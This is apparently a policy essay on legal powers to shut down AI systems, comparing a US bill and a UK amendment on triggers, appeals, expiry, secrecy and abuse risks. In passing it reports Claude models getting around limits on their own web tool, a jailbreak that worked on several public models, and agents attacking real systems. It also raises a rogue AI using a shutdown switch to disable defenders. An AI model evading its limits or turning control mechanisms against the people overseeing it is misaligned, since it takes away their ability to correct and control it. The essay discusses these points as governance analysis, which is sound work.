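The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defence work, but it wasn't a shutdown, because everyone else could go on using Claude. A government also has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to stop a company from serving other customers, so the appeals court's decision doesn't mean judges would accept a shutdown order on similar grounds.

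The dispute shows how hard it can be to prove that a government is retaliating. The same quarrel could look like punishment for speech under one law and a reasonable precaution under another. A company challenging a shutdown order would face the same difficulty, because an official who wanted revenge would cite a security risk, and that risk might be real.

It also suggests that the wording of a trigger matters a great deal. The Pentagon won by showing a reasonable fear of what Anthropic might do. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to determine that an incident had occurred, which is harder to fake.

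### Vague grounds and wide discretion

That protection is weaker than it looks, because Lieu's definition of loss of control doesn't require any harm. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got around limits on their own web tool, in some cases during fairly ordinary work. An official could argue that this kind of behavior counted as a covered incident. Any order would still have to be proportionate, but the company's own disclosure would have given the government a legal argument for issuing one. Companies that expected this might investigate less thoroughly or write vaguer reports, which would reduce safety.

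Sobel's amendment, NC12, requires a much more serious trigger, so a minister couldn't easily use it over a trivial incident. Its main weakness is that it leaves so much to regulations, including the open-ended enforcement powers in the text published by UK Parliament.

British campaigners have criticised this kind of delegation in other laws. When ministers sought powers to change online safety rules by regulation, Anna Cardaso of the civil liberties group Liberty said lawmakers have to consider "what a future government could do with those powers", as quoted in Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms*. James Baker of the Open Rights Group added that a future government might interpret "harm" very differently. The technology lawyer Neil Brown accepted regulations for details of implementation, but not for policy decisions affecting millions of people. By that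 standard, regulations could reasonably specify what switch a data centre must install, but Parliament should decide who can order its use and for how long.

According to amendment papers published by UK Parliament, the Lords committee on delegated powers has already questioned provisions in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers rewrite parts of the future Act, including the rules on scrutiny of codes of practice. Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing those provisions, but his own last-resort clause would still leave a lot to ministers' discretion.

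### Threats that never become orders

A government can also get what it wants without issuing an order. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. A company is more likely to agree to such a request if it knows that the official making it can shut down its main product.

Americans call this kind of pressure jawboning. Appeals and reports to Parliament do little to limit it, because they apply only once there is an order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests requiring officials to disclose their relevant communications with AI companies, with protection for classified and private information. Senators Cruz and Wyden have introduced a bill on the subject.

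Disclosure would be easy to add to either proposal. Officials could log every request to slow, restrict or withdraw a model, and send the log to a parliamentary or congressional committee each month. They would be less likely to ask for political favours if they knew that members of the opposition would read about it. They could still make proper requests informally, since a private phone call is often the quickest way to deal with an emergency.

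### What critics have said about the 2026 proposals

Civil liberties groups seem to have said very little about NC12 or Lieu's bill. Most of the detailed criticism concerns the June export order against Anthropic.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that export controls are "uniquely susceptible to abuse", especially when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. It helped establish in the 1990s that the First Amendment protects computer code, and it thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. The group still accepts that the real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules, provided they are rational and evenhanded.

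The R Street Institute worries that once an export order has worked, any later administration can use one against an inconvenient company. It also points out that the government did nothing about other public models on which the same jailbreak worked. Just Security, a legal website, likewise found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth encouraged suspicion by publicly celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government, however, described the order as a reluctant last resort.

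Writing for Cato, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that this informal system was worse than formal licensing, which Cato also opposes. With licensing, a law would at least specify what officials could do, and officials would have to publish their reasons and allow an appeal. In the June dispute, Anthropic had to negotiate privately, and outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

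Lieu's bill meets part of this criticism. It lists the incidents that would justify an order and lets the company challenge it in court, but doesn't require officials to publish their reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which supports the bill, also criticised the June order. Its president, Brad Carson, said that the government must be able to block dangerous models in extraordinary situations, but called for the "utmost care" to protect such decisions from political favouritism.

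Criticism of the bill itself has come mostly from conservative commentators. Charles's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) warns in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim", although the article describes the incidents that would have to happen first. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. That criticism was easier to make in July, before several more companies' agents were found to have attacked real systems.

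Industry bodies have been more active on the Pentagon dispute. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association expressed concern about the September ruling. In Britain, Smith has attacked the government's October clause on AI, partly because regulatory friction already delays access to models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States.

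### Could somebody else use the switch?

A switch that lets a minister turn off a data centre could let a criminal or a foreign government do the same. This has happened with other official access built into networks. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Greece tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, using functions in Vodafone's equipment designed for lawful wiretapping. In December 2015, hackers took over the remote controls of Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to roughly 225,000 customers.

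The danger depends on how engineers build the switch. If every British data centre installed the same remotely controlled device, someone who broke into one control system might be able to turn off hundreds of sites at once. That would do far more damage than a single wrongful shutdown, and would appeal to an enemy at the start of a war. A rogue AI system could also use the switch, for example to disable the computers that defenders were using against it.

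NC12 doesn't require a remote switch, so the regulations could leave it to staff on site to turn off the machines. Before doing so, staff could check the order by calling back on a number they already had and require a second official to confirm it. This might take ten minutes, which is a reasonable delay in most emergencies, but it wouldn't work if the operator was hostile.

Nitzberg's idea of chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a message from the authorities carries a larger risk. An attacker could shut the chips down just by blocking the messages, without having to forge an order. The chips could be allowed to run for a day or so without a message, but that would also let a rogue system keep running for that long.

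Software agents need similar protection from fake orders, as the *ShutdownMod* tests showed. A digital signature helps, provided nobody steals the key, so officials would need a way to cancel a stolen key quickly. The annual exercises should test that as well as the shutdown itself.

### Who checks an order, and when?

Neither proposal requires an independent check before an order takes effect. The table shows what would happen afterwards.

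| Time | Lieu's bill | Sobel's NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The Secretary consults two other officials | No consultation required |
| Within 48 hours | The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force | No equivalent |
| Within seven days | The Secretary has five days to answer a request, after which silence counts as refusal | The minister must give Parliament the order and the reasons for it |
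| Within 60 days | The company can ask a federal appeals court to review the order | No special deadline |
| Special right to go to court | Only for the company under the order | Only after officials have used their enforcement powers against the operator |
| Automatic expiry | None | None |

A company that waited 48 hours to ask for reconsideration might not get an answer until the seventh day, if it got one at all. It could instead go straight to court and request an urgent pause of the order. Asking the Secretary first might delay its case, because American courts often treat an order as not yet final for a company that is still waiting for the agency to reconsider it. A well-advised company might therefore skip reconsideration, even though it is the quickest remedy in the bill.

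A company could also disobey the order. The Secretary would have to offer it a hearing before fining it, but the same department that gave the order would hold the hearing, and by then the company could owe $20 million for each day it had disobeyed. Few companies would take that risk, even if they thought the order was unlawful.

The export order lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to Anthropic's notice, quoted by Willison (2026). Under either proposal's deadlines, the first week would have passed without an independent ruling unless the company had persuaded a court to act urgently. The Pentagon dispute took about seven months to get from the original accusation to the appeals court's decision, and Lieu's bill would send challenges to that same court.

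Parliament would hear about a British shutdown sooner. But reporting an order to Parliament doesn't provide a way to appeal it, and a minister whose party controls the Commons has little to fear from a debate. If the order came during the summer recess, the debate might be weeks away. MPs would still learn the minister's reasons, whereas Anthropic complained that the letter it received in June gave no specific details of the security concern.

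NC12, which the British government rejected, is more open than the vendor-related directions the government proposed. Under the government's proposal, the minister could forbid a company to disclose that it had received a direction, if secrecy was necessary and proportionate for national security. The minister would normally have to publish a notice of each direction, but could leave out anything that might harm national security. NC12 has no such exception. Lieu's bill falls in between, because it would exempt companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information laws but wouldn't forbid companies to talk about an order.

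Britain already has a better model for an urgent power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can approve an urgent warrant to intercept someone's communications, but a senior judge must review it within three working days, and it lapses if the judge refuses. Under the same rule for AI shutdowns, the minister could stop a system immediately, and a judge would then review the evidence whether or not anybody sued. The judge could also hear from the data centre's other customers.

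A judge who knows little about AI might let a dangerous system restart. An independent technical adviser would help, as would letting the judge narrow an order without cancelling it. Following a recommendation by the Lords Constitution Committee, Clement-Jones has proposed a right of appeal elsewhere in the bill, for companies penalised for disobeying a national security direction. They could appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which would decide the case on its merits and could hear secret evidence. A company whose data centre is closed should arguably have the same right.

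### Making an order run out

If an order lapses unless it is renewed, the government has to explain why the emergency isn't over. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a strict version of this rule for the aftermath of terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a week or two. Keeping the powers for the next two months would take a majority vote in the legislature, then 60% for another two months, then 70%, and 80% after that. Ackerman also wanted members of the opposition to control the committees overseeing the emergency.

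The rising thresholds are meant to stop a government from using its ordinary majority to prolong an emergency indefinitely. They would need to be fairly high in Britain. Labour won 63% of the Commons seats in the 2024 election, so it could have passed the 60% stage without votes from other parties, but would have needed some at 70%.

Ackerman's scheme fits a general emergency better than an order against one company. Politicians voting on whether a particular business should reopen could easily be influenced by its popularity, its donations or the jobs in their constituencies. The scheme is also too slow for most AI incidents, which engineers may resolve within days. A judge could sensibly handle individual orders, while Parliament votes on anything broader, such as halting all AI systems of a certain kind.

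An expiry date does little to limit the power if the person who gave the order can extend it alone. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades.

Officials could evade a time limit on shutdown orders by renewing them repeatedly, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did with trading suspensions. The law let the commission suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without a hearing, but it kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year with consecutive ten-day orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the commission couldn't keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. A shutdown law should therefore require new evidence for a new order, or a judge's approval to extend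 the old one.

If the evidence is still good when the deadline arrives, the government could take it to the judge, so a deadline shouldn't release a dangerous system too soon, as supporters may worry it would. The case is harder if engineers still don't understand what went wrong. A judge could extend the order for a short period at a time while they investigated, but the government would have to report on their progress each time.

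An AI shutdown order should state what would allow the system to restart, even if officials have to revise the conditions as they learn more. Aircraft groundings suggest how this could work. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, American regulators grounded the 171 planes with the same kind of panel. Less than three weeks later, they approved an inspection procedure that each plane had to pass before flying again, so airlines knew what they had to do.

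NC12's conditions for reopening a data centre are a partial safeguard, but the clause doesn't specify who decides whether an operator has met them. Lieu's bill sets no conditions for restarting a model. As far as outsiders could tell, the June letter set none either, so Anthropic had to negotiate for the model's release.

### The case for trusting the government

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would object to many of these safeguards. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they say that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive in an emergency, because it has better information, can keep secrets and can act quickly. They accept that the executive makes mistakes and sometimes abuses its powers, but argue that judges, who know less, are unlikely to do better, and that stopping bad measures also means delaying good ones.

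The need to act quickly is a good reason not to require a judge's approval before an AI shutdown, but it has little bearing on whether a judge should review the decision three days later, when the system is already off.

The argument that the government has better information is much weaker for AI than for terrorism. A government may know things about a terrorist group that nobody else does, but the best evidence about a misbehaving model is usually on its developer's computers, as it was in July. A hearing where the developer could explain its logs might therefore improve the government's decision as well as protect the company.

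Posner and Vermeule also doubt that law is the main restraint on presidents, and put more weight on politics and public opinion. The June dispute gives their view some support. No court ruled against the export order, but the government lifted it within three weeks, after much criticism. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as part of a volatile approach to AI, though that reading also suggests that outside pressure can work.

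Public pressure protects some companies much better than others. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, rich investors and plenty of journalists willing to report its side. A small developer, or a hosting company whose customers include an unpopular campaign group, would have none of these. They most need mandatory review of every order by a judge, because a government could shut them down with few people noticing.
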